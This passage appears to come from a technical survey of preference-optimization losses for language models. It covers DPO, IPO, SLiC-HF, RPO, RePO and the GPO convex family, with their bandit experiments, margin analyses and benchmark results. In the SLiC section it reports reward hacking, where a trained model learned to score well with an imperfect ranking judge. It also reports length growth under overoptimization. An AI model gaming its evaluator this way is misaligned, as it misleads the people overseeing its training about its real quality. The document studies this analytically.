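DPO has no such balance point on these data. Its margins keep growing, and the probability of y1 approaches 1 for any β. IPO can also put nearly all the probability on y1 if β is small enough. At β = 0.1, IPO's adjacent margins are 6.7 nats and y1 has a probability of 0.999, while at β = 10 the three probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31.

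### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran this example for 18,000 training steps with ten random seeds. DPO converged on y1 at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference when τ was large. Tang and colleagues repeated the test at β = 1 with six losses. The logistic loss and two others whose gradients shrink but never reach zero converged on y1. The squared loss and two losses whose gradients fall to zero and stay there kept the policy closer to the reference.

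A second experiment concerns a response that never wins a comparison, which is common when a dataset is small and the space of responses is huge. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives the probability of such a response to zero at every τ, while IPO lowers it by an amount that depends on τ. The dataset printed in the paper can't produce this result because it only compares the other two responses, each of which wins once, so neither loss would change the third response's probability. Adding one comparison that the third response loses does produce it. At β = 1, IPO then gives the three responses probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, while DPO has no finite minimizer.

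The most realistic of their tests has 1,000 responses that raters like equally well, so the right policy is the uniform reference. Training sees only 1,000 random comparisons, and the average response appears in two of them. Many responses therefore win or lose every comparison by chance. DPO fit these chance results at every τ and gave some losing responses probabilities as low as e^(−57). IPO also did badly when τ was low, but it came close to the uniform policy as τ rose. In a version with 100 responses, both methods approached the right policy as the data grew, and IPO needed far fewer comparisons than DPO.

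The correct answer in this experiment is the reference model itself, so the setup favours whichever method moves less from it. The experiment is good evidence that IPO's coefficient works, but weaker evidence that IPO learns better when the correct answer differs from the reference.

In a fourth experiment, three of the four responses form a cycle. y1 beats y2 99% of the time, y2 beats y3 75% of the time and y3 beats y1 75% of the time, while y4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y4 and DPO favoured y1, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute to the extreme 99% preference. That explanation is doubtful because, when all pairs are equally common, the scores that minimize the logistic loss rank responses by their average win rate, just as IPO does. Those averages are 0.69 for y4 and 0.50 for y1, so a fully trained DPO policy should also put y4 first. An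 uneven sample or unfinished training could explain why DPO favoured y1.

None of these experiments involves a language model, and the paper leaves that test to future work.

### What a common target costs

IPO can distinguish a 60% preference from a 90% one only by averaging over multiple labels. When each pair has a single label, every pair has the same target. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows this by rewriting IPO as a classification problem with soft labels. Each preferred response gets a soft label of σ(1/2), or 0.62, and each rejected one gets 0.38, whether the choice was a toss-up between two good summaries or a clear rejection of a dangerous answer.

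Rho objects that this target is too high for subtle preferences and too low for obvious ones, which can make IPO overly conservative. The objection is stronger for obvious preferences. A 55% preference gets the full target if the model fits each recorded label separately, but its best margin is only a tenth of 1/β when averaged over many raters. The margins for obvious preferences stay close together however many raters vote. At β = 0.1, the best margins for 90% and 100% preferences differ by only 2 nats. A common target does little harm when a program checks the answers and every error is equally bad.

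Later methods give each pair its own margin. *AMaPO* (2025) describes one such method, DPO with an offset, which takes the margin from an external reward model's scores. Rho trains a reward model first and uses its margins to reweight the DPO loss. Both bring back the reward model that offline losses were meant to remove.

The pull on well-separated pairs also has a drawback. Suppose ten responses have a strict order and the data compare every pair once. Extending the three-response calculation shows that neighbours end up only 0.2/β apart and the first and last end up 1.8/β apart, or 2 nats and 18 nats at β = 0.1. Part of the training goes toward narrowing the gap between the best and worst responses, though no rater asked for that.

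*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's target for the model's log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses is the reference's log-ratio plus 1/(2τ). If the reference favours the rejected response by 12 nats and 1/(2τ) is 10, the loss reaches zero while the model still favours the rejected response by 2 nats, or about seven to one. A developer can lower τ to correct such pairs, but that also lets the model move further from the reference on all the others.

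A β that works well for DPO also does not carry over to the squared loss, and no fixed factor converts one to the other. In a summarization experiment with labels from an 11-billion-parameter preference model, Tang and colleagues found that the squared loss did best at β near 1, while most of the other losses did best near 10. In a second experiment, with human labels, nearly all the losses did best between 0.1 and 1.

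A response's average win rate depends on its opponents. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution guarantees that IPO will rank a response first when it beats every other response head to head. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. With uniform sampling, the win rates are 0.53 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.33 for C. IPO therefore ranks B first, because B beats C so often. Sampling C less often can put A first. This problem does not arise under the Bradley–Terry model, where IPO preserves the order of the responses for any sampling distribution that covers them all.

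### What the loss bounds and what it leaves free

IPO limits a difference of log-ratios. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, stress that this does not keep either response's probability near its reference value. As in DPO, both probabilities can rise or fall by the same factor without changing the margin.

In the three-response bandit this freedom does not exist, because the comparisons connect all the responses and the probabilities must sum to one. The freedom returns if y3 is removed from the data, leaving only the comparison between y1 and y2. At β = 1 the loss then requires only that y1 be e times as probable as y2, so probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0 for y1, y2 and y3 satisfy it, as do 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67.

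The restoring gradient depends only on the margin ρ, so it cannot correct such a shift. If training has made both responses in a pair a million times less probable but their margin is exactly 1/β, the gradient on that pair is zero.

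## Sequence likelihood calibration: a hinge loss that stops and a supervised term that anchors

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) combines a ranking loss on pairs of texts with a supervised loss on single texts. The ranking loss is a hinge, so its gradient is zero once the preferred text is sufficiently more probable than the other. The supervised loss rises whenever the text it is computed on becomes less probable.

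### From similarity rankings to human preferences

SLiC predates DPO and began as a way to improve summaries and similar texts without human preferences. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) addresses a weakness of ordinary fine-tuning. A typical dataset has one target text per input, such as one human-written summary per article. Training raises the probability of that text but never compares other plausible outputs with each other, so the model's most probable output is often not its best.

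Their remedy was to have the fine-tuned model write several candidates for each training input and to rank them by similarity to the target text. The similarity score compares the model's internal representations of the two texts. Training then continues on pairs of candidates, where y+ is closer to the target than y−, with the loss

max(0, δ − log P(y+) + log P(y−)).

P is the probability under the model being trained, and δ is the required gap in nats.

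They also tried scaling δ by the difference in similarity, so that clearer pairs got larger margins. On four summarization datasets, the fixed margin improved the average ROUGE score (a measure of word overlap with human summaries) by 4.27% relative to the fine-tuned model, and the scaled margin by 3.63%. IPO's critics want a separate margin for each pair, but here such margins did not improve on a fixed one. Similarity is a crude measure of quality, though, so margins based on better estimates of the quality gap might still help.

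A year later, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced similarity with human preference. Their full loss is

max(0, δ − log P(y+) + log P(y−)) − λ log P(y_ref).

The target text y_ref is either the human-written text from the SFT data or the best of the model's own candidates. Its subscript does not refer to the reference policy. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the supervised term, and δ was 1 in the paper's experiments.

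There are two ways to obtain the preference pairs. Direct training uses existing human comparisons, even though other models generated the responses. In sample-and-rank, the SFT model generates eight candidates per prompt, and a ranking model trained on the human comparisons runs a knockout tournament among them. Each of the seven matches gives one pair.

### A constant push, then none

For comparison with DPO and IPO, it helps to write the hinge in terms of the log-ratio margin, as Tang and colleagues do:

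max(0, 1 − βρ).

While ρ is below 1/β, a descent step raises it with constant strength β. Above that threshold, the gradient is exactly zero. At β = 0.1, the threshold is 10 nats. At 9.9 nats, the hinge gradient is still at full strength, while IPO's gradient has shrunk to 1% of its initial value.

Once a pair with unanimous labels passes the threshold, its hinge loss has zero gradient. A large training step, or an update on a different pair, can raise the margin to 30 nats. IPO would then lower the margin, but the hinge loss would leave it there.

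The three-response bandit from the IPO experiments shows both effects. With a and b again the margins of the two adjacent pairs, the total loss at β = 1 is

max(0, 1 − a) + max(0, 1 − b) + max(0, 1 − a − b),

which is zero whenever a and b are both at least 1. If training starts from the uniform reference and adjusts one score per response in small steps, a and b rise together. The outer pair reaches its threshold first, when a = b = 1/2, and stops contributing. The two adjacent pairs continue to a = b = 1, where all training ends. The probabilities are then proportional to e², e and 1, or about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

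IPO ended at 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15 on the same data because it penalized the outer pair for exceeding its target margin. Under the hinge, the outer margin ends at 2, twice the threshold, with no penalty for the excess. The difference between the two losses grows with longer rankings. If the data compare every pair among ten strictly ordered responses, the hinge reaches zero only when each neighbouring pair is at least 1/β apart. At β = 0.1, the first and last responses are then at least 90 nats apart, compared with 18 under IPO.

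The final policy also depends on the initial one, and training stops near the reference because it started there. Setting a = b = 100 gives y1 nearly all the probability and has the same loss of zero, so the minimizer is not unique. The equivalence theorem still applies but is not very informative here, because both policies are optimal for some reward function that minimizes the hinge.

### What disagreement does to the hinge

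Suppose a fraction p of raters prefers the first response in a pair, with p above one half. The average loss is

p max(0, 1 − βρ) + (1 − p) max(0, 1 + βρ).

Between ρ = −1/β and ρ = 1/β, both terms are positive and the sum simplifies to 1 − (2p − 1)βρ, which falls as ρ grows. Above 1/β, the first term is zero and the second keeps rising with slope (1 − p)β. The minimum is therefore at the corner,

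ρ = 1/β,

for every p strictly between 1/2 and 1. Disagreement thus makes the best margin unique and supplies the missing pull from above, but it does not affect where that margin lies.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO | IPO | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | anything from −10 to 10 |
| 0.55 | 2.0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 1 | infinite | 10 | anything from 10 up |

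These are the best margins in nats at β = 0.1. A fully trained hinge model gives a 55% preference the same margin as a 99% preference.

Early stopping preserves some of the distinction between strong and weak preferences. Below the threshold, the average upward push on the margin is proportional to 2p − 1, so the margin for a 99% preference grows about ten times as fast as the margin for a 55% preference. Above the threshold, the pull back down is weak when raters nearly agree. At p = 0.99, it is about 1% as strong as the upward push below the threshold.

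### Two losses called SLiC

The hinge loss in the two SLiC papers compares raw likelihoods without a reference policy. Tang and colleagues also list a hinge loss under the name SLiC, but theirs uses ρ and omits the supervised term. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested both forms of the hinge in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, calling the original "hinge" and the version with a reference "hinge-norm".

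The two losses differ by the reference's own opinion of the pair, since

log[π_θ(y_w)/π_θ(y_l)] = ρ + log[π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)].

Take δ = 1 and β = 1, and consider one pair that the reference already ranks correctly by 2 nats and another that it ranks wrongly by 2 nats:

| Reference favours | Loss | Change ρ at which training stops | Final odds, preferred to rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, by 2 nats | Raw hinge | 0 | 7.4 to 1 |
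| Preferred response, by 2 nats | Hinge on ρ | 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Rejected response, by 2 nats | Raw hinge | 3 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Rejected response, by 2 nats | Hinge on ρ | 1 | 1 to 2.7 |

The raw hinge leaves the first pair unchanged and fully corrects the second. The hinge on ρ and IPO each move both pairs by the same amount, so they widen the margin on the pair that was already ranked correctly and leave the other pair misranked.

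But the raw hinge sets no common limit on how far pairs can move from the reference. A pair that starts 50 nats on the wrong side must move 51 nats before its gradient vanishes. Length alone can easily create such gaps, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, and longer responses usually have lower totals. If raters prefer a response that is 20 tokens longer, and each extra token lowers its log-probability by 2 nats, the pair starts 40 nats on the wrong side. With ρ, the reference has the same 40-nat gap, so the two cancel at the start of training.

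Liu and Zhao's group compared the losses on summaries and on dialogue, using a 770-million-parameter model and a threshold of 20 nats. They measured how often each trained model beat the target text according to two judges. One was an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, which they also used to choose checkpoints, and the other was PaLM 2-L, a general language model from Google. The win rates, in percent, were:

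| Task and source of pairs | Ranking model: raw hinge | Ranking model: hinge on ρ | PaLM 2-L: raw hinge | PaLM 2-L: hinge on ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, existing human comparisons | 86.9 | 83.9 | 60.5 | 66.6 |
| Summaries, samples from the SFT model | 90.2 | 88.0 | 67.3 | 68.5 |
| Dialogue, existing human comparisons | 36.0 | 49.6 | 15.7 | 22.9 |
| Dialogue, samples from the SFT model | 80.8 | 82.4 | 30.7 | 36.0 |

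On summaries, the raw hinge scored higher than the hinge on ρ with the ranking model but lower with PaLM 2-L. Liu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the model had learned to score well with an imperfect judge. A second reward model, meant as a more reliable check, also scored the raw hinge higher on summaries, but it was trained on the same human comparisons and may have shared the ranking model's errors. On dialogue, the hinge on ρ scored higher with every judge.

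The gap between the losses was widest on existing comparisons, where other models had written the responses. This fits the arithmetic above, because the SFT model can assign very different likelihoods to text it is unlikely to generate. When both losses included ρ, the hinge and DPO performed about equally well, and human raters showed no clear preference between them.

### What the supervised term holds in place

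The supervised term −λ log P(y_ref) is the cross-entropy loss used in SFT. It constrains the absolute probability of the target text, which no loss on ρ can do. If training has made a target text a million times less probable, the term has risen by 13.8λ, and its gradient pushes the text's log-probability back up with strength λ. Once every pair has passed the hinge's threshold, only this term still affects the model.

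Averaged over target texts from a distribution q, the term (without λ) equals

E_{y∼q}[−log π_θ(y)] = H(q) + KL(q‖π_θ),

where H(q), the entropy of q, does not depend on the model. The anchor is therefore a forward KL divergence toward the distribution of target texts. If those texts were samples from π_ref, it would be a forward KL toward the reference policy. With human-written targets, it draws the model toward the data that the SFT model was trained to imitate, which is close to the same thing if SFT worked well. It also needs no second copy of the model in memory.

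With a single target text per prompt, the supervised term is lowest when the model gives that text a probability of one. It affects other responses only through generalization and because probabilities must sum to one, so it does not pull every response back to its old probability.

In the 2022 experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared two regularizers, cross-entropy and an explicit KL penalty toward the fine-tuned model. The relative gains in ROUGE were 4.06% with cross-entropy, 4.09% with KL and 3.48% with neither, so about 85% of the gain remained without any regularization. Their KL penalty compared the two models' token probabilities along the target text, whereas RLHF's penalty uses the model's own samples. This difference may explain why their penalty behaved so much like cross-entropy.

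Liu and Zhao's group varied λ from 0 to 500 for the raw hinge, again on summaries. PaLM 2-L win rates stayed between 67.3% and 67.8%, and the group dropped the supervised term from its other experiments. A weight of 500 made oddly little difference, since the supervised term should have dominated the hinge. The code may have scaled the two terms differently than the printed formula does.

Both tests used pairs generated by the SFT model, so the hinge compared responses that were already likely under that model, and the anchor had less to correct. Neither test shows that the anchor is useless when the responses come from other models, which is where the raw hinge did worst.

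### The supervised loss as protection against an unreliable reward

A theoretical argument for the anchor came later, for the logistic loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from a policy that must perform well under a pessimistic choice of reward function:

max_π min_r { η (E_{y∼π}[r(y)] − E_{y∼π_base}[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)) + L(r) }.

L(r) is the logistic loss of the reward function r on the preference data, and π_base is a baseline policy, such as the distribution of preferred responses. The inner minimization selects a reward that fits the data but gives the policy as little advantage over the baseline as possible. When the data contain little information about a response, lowering its reward barely increases L(r), so the policy cannot gain by shifting probability to that response. The coefficient η sets the strength of this pessimism.

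The problem looks hard to solve, but it reduces to a familiar loss in three steps:

1. Exchange the maximum and the minimum, which is valid if the class of reward functions is compact and satisfies a convexity condition.
2. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the reward-tilted policy π_r, and the first and third terms together equal β log Z.
3. Write the baseline's average reward as β E_{y∼π_base}[log(π_r(y)/π_ref(y))] + β log Z. Subtracting it cancels β log Z.

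What remains, apart from a constant, is

−ηβ E_{y∼π_base}[log π_θ(y)] + L_DPO.

The first term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

The paper's smallest example has three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the data contain one comparison, in which *a* beats *b*. DPO's loss approaches its minimum whenever *b*'s probability goes to zero and *a*'s stays positive, so the loss is as low at probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 as at any others, although *c* is the worst response. Adding an SFT loss on *a* leaves probabilities of 1, 0 and 0 as the only minimum.

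The same calculation would select a even if c were the best response, because no comparison includes c. The anchor keeps the model away from bad responses outside the data, but also from good ones.

RPO also has a statistical guarantee. With N comparisons, the exact solution falls short of any competing policy by an amount that shrinks like 1/√N, if the data cover both the competitor and the baseline. The data need not cover every response a model could produce. The constants are large, though. One factor, (1 + e^R)², is about 22,000 when the largest possible reward, R, is 5.

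The three-step reduction would also work for the hinge on ρ, because it requires only that L(r) depend on reward differences. The statistical guarantee relies on the logistic likelihood, so it does not automatically apply to this hinge. It also does not cover the raw hinge, which has no reference policy.

The supervised term changes the direction of each update, while changing β in DPO only rescales the update from each pair. An SFT loss on y_w strengthens the upward push on the preferred response alone, so that response is less likely to lose probability as the gap between the two responses grows.

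In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter models, the preferred responses did keep notably higher log-probabilities under RPO than under DPO. The evidence that the answers improved is weaker. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of 150 comparisons for one model and 54% for the other, which could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second.

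### How SLiC-HF performed

The main experiment in the 2023 paper used Reddit posts and a 770-million-parameter model. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model judged each method's summaries against human-written ones, which averaged 27 words.

| Training | Win rate against human summaries | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.96% | 23.6 |
| More SFT, on responses that raters preferred | 51.65% | 31.2 |
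| More SFT, on the best of eight samples | 65.43% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 82.92% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank, anchored to SFT targets | 86.21% | 38.0 |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank, anchored to best samples | 85.51% | 37.5 |

Most of the gain came from comparing good and bad responses, since imitating only the good ones achieved much less. The choice of anchor text made little difference.

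Direct training did not converge, whereas sample-and-rank did so reliably. In direct training, the hinge loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. The 82.92% comes from a checkpoint that the ranking model selected before they had grown too much. Zhao and colleagues suspect that direct training failed to converge because the responses in the human data, which other models wrote, were too different from what their own model would produce. The raw hinge's sensitivity to length may also have contributed, though they did not test this. The loss included the supervised term throughout, but anchoring the model to short human summaries did not stop its own summaries from growing.

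The ranking model's evaluation favours the two best rows, because the same model labelled their training pairs. Human raters nevertheless confirmed the overall result. They compared four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose SLiC-HF's 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and each of the two SFT models' 5%. SLiC-HF also beat an earlier 6-billion-parameter RLHF model in 66% of comparisons, but its summaries were longer, and the two methods performed similarly after correcting for length.

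### RePO: a hinge without an anchor

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, returned to the hinge with a different margin. RePO stands for ReLU-based preference optimization, after the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its loss on a pair is

max(0, γ − M), where M = log π_θ(y_w)/|y_w| − log π_θ(y_l)/|y_l|

and |y| is the number of tokens in a response. Dividing by length removes the built-in handicap of long responses. There is no reference policy, no β and no supervised term, which leaves γ as the only coefficient to tune in the loss.

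The margin M comes from SimPO, which applies DPO's logistic loss to average log-probabilities. SimPO weights each pair by σ(β(γ − M)). As β grows, this weight approaches 1 for pairs with margins below γ and 0 for pairs with margins above it, so RePO is the limit of SimPO after dividing out the overall factor of β.

A threshold of γ = 0.4 per token corresponds to a gap of 120 nats between two 300-token responses, compared with 1 nat in SLiC-HF. In a 467-step run with this threshold, 48% of pairs had zero gradient at step 200 and 58% at step 400. Wu and colleagues regard this as useful filtering, since training concentrates on the pairs that the model has not yet separated.

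They compared RePO with other methods on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rates were:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, newer preference data | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 24.0 | 19.0 | 24.0 | 48.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9 | 24.1 | 33.9 | 65.1 |
| DPO | 40.2 | 20.3 | 48.2 | 70.4 |
| SimPO | 43.8 | 30.2 | 55.6 | 72.4 |
| RePO | 46.7 | 30.4 | 57.7 | 73.6 |

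RePO's lead over SimPO ranges from 0.2 to 2.9 points. SLiC-HF did much worse than RePO even though both use a hinge, so the margin seems to matter more than the shape of the loss. Wu and colleagues list tuning ranges for the other preference methods but not for SLiC-HF, so SLiC-HF may have been at a disadvantage.

A cleaner test of the hinge keeps DPO's margin ρ and changes only the loss. With the hinge, the win rate rose from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama 3 and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma 2. RePO++, a hybrid that uses the logistic weight below the threshold and zero weight above it, reached 50.8% and 71.8%, respectively. These gains are somewhat larger than the earlier results on summaries would suggest, but they come from only two models.

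Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer the hinge. On a bounded interval, max(0, −x) is proportional to the tightest convex function lying below the 0–1 loss, which counts ranking errors, and they conclude that minimizing one also minimizes the other. Their conclusion holds for a single pair with an undisputed label. If even a few raters disagree, the average of max(0, −x) is lowest at x = 0, where the model expresses no preference. A positive γ moves this minimum away from zero, to M = γ, as in the calculation for noisy labels above, but the resulting loss is no longer the tightest convex bound.

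A zero gradient beyond the threshold does not prevent overoptimization when the threshold is too high. As RePO's threshold γ rose from 0 to 1, the average margin kept growing, while win rates first improved and then fell. Lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it fixed. RePO also lacks SLiC-HF's supervised term, which would resist a fall in the probabilities of both responses.

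## The general convex family: how slope, curvature and tail set the strength of restraint

The logistic, squared and hinge losses are all functions of the scaled margin βρ. Generalized preference optimization (GPO) replaces them with a general convex function f of the same margin. How strongly the loss keeps the policy near the reference depends on the slope and curvature of f at zero margin and on its tail (its behaviour at large margins).

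### Reward learning as classification

Tang and colleagues treat a reward model as a binary classifier. The input is a pair of responses, y1 and y2, and the label is +1 if the rater preferred y1 and −1 if y2. The prediction is the reward difference r(y1) − r(y2). A positive difference predicts that the rater preferred y1, so the prediction times the label is positive whenever the classifier is right.

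The 0–1 loss counts the classifier's errors directly, but gradient descent cannot minimize it because it is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. The usual fix is to replace it with a smoother function f of the prediction times the label. Multiplying by the label puts the preferred response first, so the training loss becomes the average of f(r(y_w) − r(y_l)). Replacing the reward difference with βρ, as in the derivation of DPO, turns this into a loss for the language model.

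Statisticians have studied such functions for decades, and each one yields a preference loss. With x standing for βρ, the GPO paper lists six:

| Loss | f(x) | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−x)) | Logistic regression; used in DPO |
| Squared | (x − 1)² | Least squares; used in IPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − x) | Support vector machines; used in SLiC |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers |
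| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − x)² | A smooth relative of the hinge |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^x)² | Classification with outliers in the data |

Tang and colleagues define GPO as a family of convex losses, but the Savage loss is not convex. It is concave below x = −log 2, a margin of about −7 nats at β = 0.1. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos (2008), in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, deliberately gave up convexity so that the loss would level off for examples the classifier gets badly wrong, many of which are mislabelled. They argue that f need not be convex, provided that the lowest achievable average loss is concave in p, the share of labels favouring one side.

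The limits that Hu and colleagues proved for DPO and IPO also apply to the other choices of f in GPO. Their theorems cover quasi-convex functions, which may fall and then rise but never fall again, and every f in GPO is quasi-convex.

### What a negative slope at zero guarantees

Tang and colleagues require f′(0) < 0. Training starts at ρ = 0, so the first step then raises the margin of the preferred response. For a convex f that is differentiable at zero, this condition also gives Bayes consistency, which means that if more than half of raters prefer y1 to y2, the prediction that minimizes the average loss is positive. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, prove that a convex loss has this property if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there.

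A loss that slopes downward everywhere can still fail to reflect a majority preference if it is not differentiable at zero. One of the paper's examples equals e^(−2x) for negative x and e^(−x) for positive x, which puts a kink at zero. Whenever p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the average loss is lowest at zero, so a 60% majority produces a margin of zero. The unshifted hinge max(0, −x) from the discussion of RePO has a similar kink and a similar problem.

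Bartlett and colleagues also bound how far ranking accuracy can fall below the best possible for a given excess loss. Suppose the average loss exceeds its lowest possible value by 0.01. The share of correctly ranked comparisons is then within 1 percentage point of the best possible with the hinge loss, within 10 points with the squared or truncated quadratic loss, and within 14 with the exponential loss. In general, a flatter f gives a tighter bound. Curvature weakens this guarantee, although it also supplies the restraint near the reference, as shown below.

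Bayes consistency concerns only the sign of the margin, so it does not by itself restrain the margin's size. The same paper includes another Bayes-consistent example, the non-convex loss 1 − tanh(x), where x is the margin. If 51% of raters prefer the first response, the average loss is 1 − 0.02 tanh(x), which keeps falling as x grows, so even a nearly even split would push the margin to infinity.

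The guarantee also assumes that the classifier can choose its prediction for each pair separately, but a policy can't do this because its margins are differences between scores for single responses. This is why IPO's squared loss could rank B above A in the earlier example even though most raters preferred A. Tang and colleagues conjecture that some of the consistency results carry over to scores when the Bradley–Terry model roughly holds, but they don't prove it.

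### The expansion around the reference

If βρ is small, a second-order Taylor expansion approximates any smooth f:

E[f(βρ)] ≈ f(0) − |f′(0)| β E[ρ] + f″(0) β² · ½E[ρ²].

The constant f(0) has no effect on training. The next term pushes preferred responses up relative to rejected ones, and alone it would increase every margin without limit. The last term, the regularizer, contains the μ-weighted squared loss, ½E[ρ²], which is zero when every margin is zero and grows as margins move away from zero in either direction.

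The regularizer does not depend on which response won, since swapping y_w and y_l changes the sign of ρ but not its square. It does depend on which responses are in the data and how often they are paired. The preference term is proportional to β and the regularizer to β², so raising β strengthens the regularizer relative to the preference term. β, which originally weighted an explicit penalty, can therefore still act as a restraint inside f.

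When the two responses in a pair are independent draws from μ, ½E[ρ²] equals the variance of log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] under μ. Tang and colleagues derive this identity for responses drawn from the policy itself, but the same argument works for any μ. Adding a constant to the log ratio doesn't change its variance, so the regularizer is zero even if training has halved the probability of every response in the data. Tang and colleagues are therefore slightly too strong in describing the minimum as the point where π_θ equals π_ref on every response in the data.

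Completing the square shows what all smooth members of the family have in common. Up to a constant and a positive factor, the expanded loss is

E[(β′ρ − 1)²], where β′ = β |f″(0)/f′(0)|.

This is the IPO loss with a rescaled coefficient. Near the reference, every smooth loss behaves like IPO, and the ratio of its curvature to its slope determines the β of the equivalent IPO loss.

| Loss | f′(0) | f″(0) | Curvature/slope ratio | Push left at βρ = 1 | Push left at βρ = 3 |
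|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 54% | 9% |
| Savage | −1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 42% | 2% |
| Exponential | −1 | 1 | 1 | 37% | 5% |
| Squared | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −200% |
| Truncated quadratic | −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | −1 | 0 | none | 0 from here on | 0 |

For a pair whose labels all agree, the last two columns give the upward push on the margin as a percentage of the push at ρ = 0. A negative number means the loss pulls the margin back down.

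DPO at β = 0.1 thus starts out like IPO at β = 0.05, which has a target margin of 20 nats. The two are still close at a margin of 10 nats, where DPO's push is 54% of its initial strength and IPO's is 50%. At 20 nats, IPO's push is zero, but DPO's is still 24% of its initial strength. The exponential loss departs from its quadratic approximation sooner. At β = 0.1 it starts out like IPO with a target of 10 nats, but at that margin it still has 37% of its initial push, while IPO's is zero.

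The hinge has no curvature at zero, so its expansion there contains only the preference term. This term correctly describes the hinge's constant push near the reference but does not capture the corner at ρ = 1/β, where the push ends. The hinge's restraint comes entirely from that corner.

The ratio also depends on how one writes the loss. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos originally used e^(2x) in the Savage loss where the GPO paper uses e^x. Using e^(2x) doubles the ratio from 1/2 to 1 and has the same effect as doubling β.

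Tang and colleagues connect their ratio to later work by the same two researchers, but that work ranks the losses in the opposite order. *A View of Margin Losses as Regularizers of Probability Estimates* (Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, 2015) defines a loss's regularization strength by how little the estimated probability changes when the classifier's output changes. At zero output, this strength is 4 for the logistic loss and 2 for the exponential loss, in both cases 2 divided by the GPO ratio. The order reverses because a classifier with a logistic loss needs a larger output than one with an exponential loss to express the same probability. In classification, this means that errors in the output change the probability less, which counts as stronger regularization. In preference training, the larger output is a larger departure from the reference, so the same property counts as weaker regularization.

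### What happens after the margin has grown

Where the expansion is no longer accurate, the tail of f determines the strength of regularization. Tang and colleagues distinguish two cases for a pair with unanimous labels. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses have a negative slope at every margin, so they keep increasing the margin, but with a shrinking gradient. The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop increasing it at ρ = 1/β, and the squared loss reduces it beyond that point.

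The exponential loss shows that the local ratio and the tail are separate sources of restraint. Its local ratio is 1, the same as the squared loss's, so the two losses behave alike at first. But its tail resembles the logistic loss's, so when labels are unanimous the margin grows without limit, as it did in the three-response bandit.

The truncated quadratic equals the squared loss up to the target and is flat beyond it, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the squared loss's slope reversing past the target. On the same bandit at β = 1, starting from the uniform reference, the truncated quadratic lets the outer pair overshoot the target and approaches the hinge's end point. The best response has a probability of 0.67 at that end point, compared with 0.56 under the squared loss.

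Training runs suggest that the ratio and the tail both matter. In one of Tang and colleagues' summarization experiments, the squared and truncated quadratic losses kept the lowest median KL divergence from the starting model when β was large. Only these two of the six losses combine a ratio of 1 with a gradient that reaches zero. The exponential loss, which has a ratio of 1 but a gradient that never reaches zero, behaved like the logistic and Savage losses, and the hinge loss fell in between. At small β, the six losses were hard to tell apart.

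A rising tail has a theoretical drawback, however. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that any strictly decreasing loss, convex or not, is compatible with a wide class of models of human choice, including Bradley–Terry. IPO's squared loss fails this condition because it rises beyond its target, and that rise is what pulls an overshooting margin back. In a small test of non-convexity, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with each of three non-convex losses, and the resulting models won between 45% and 55% of comparisons against the model trained with the exponential loss.

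### The other tail

When raters disagree, the downward pull on a margin of 60 nats depends on the slope of f at −60β, so the shape of f at negative margins matters too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares losses by how fast this left-hand tail rises. It rises linearly for the logistic loss and the hinge, quadratically for the squared loss and cubically for a cubed hinge.

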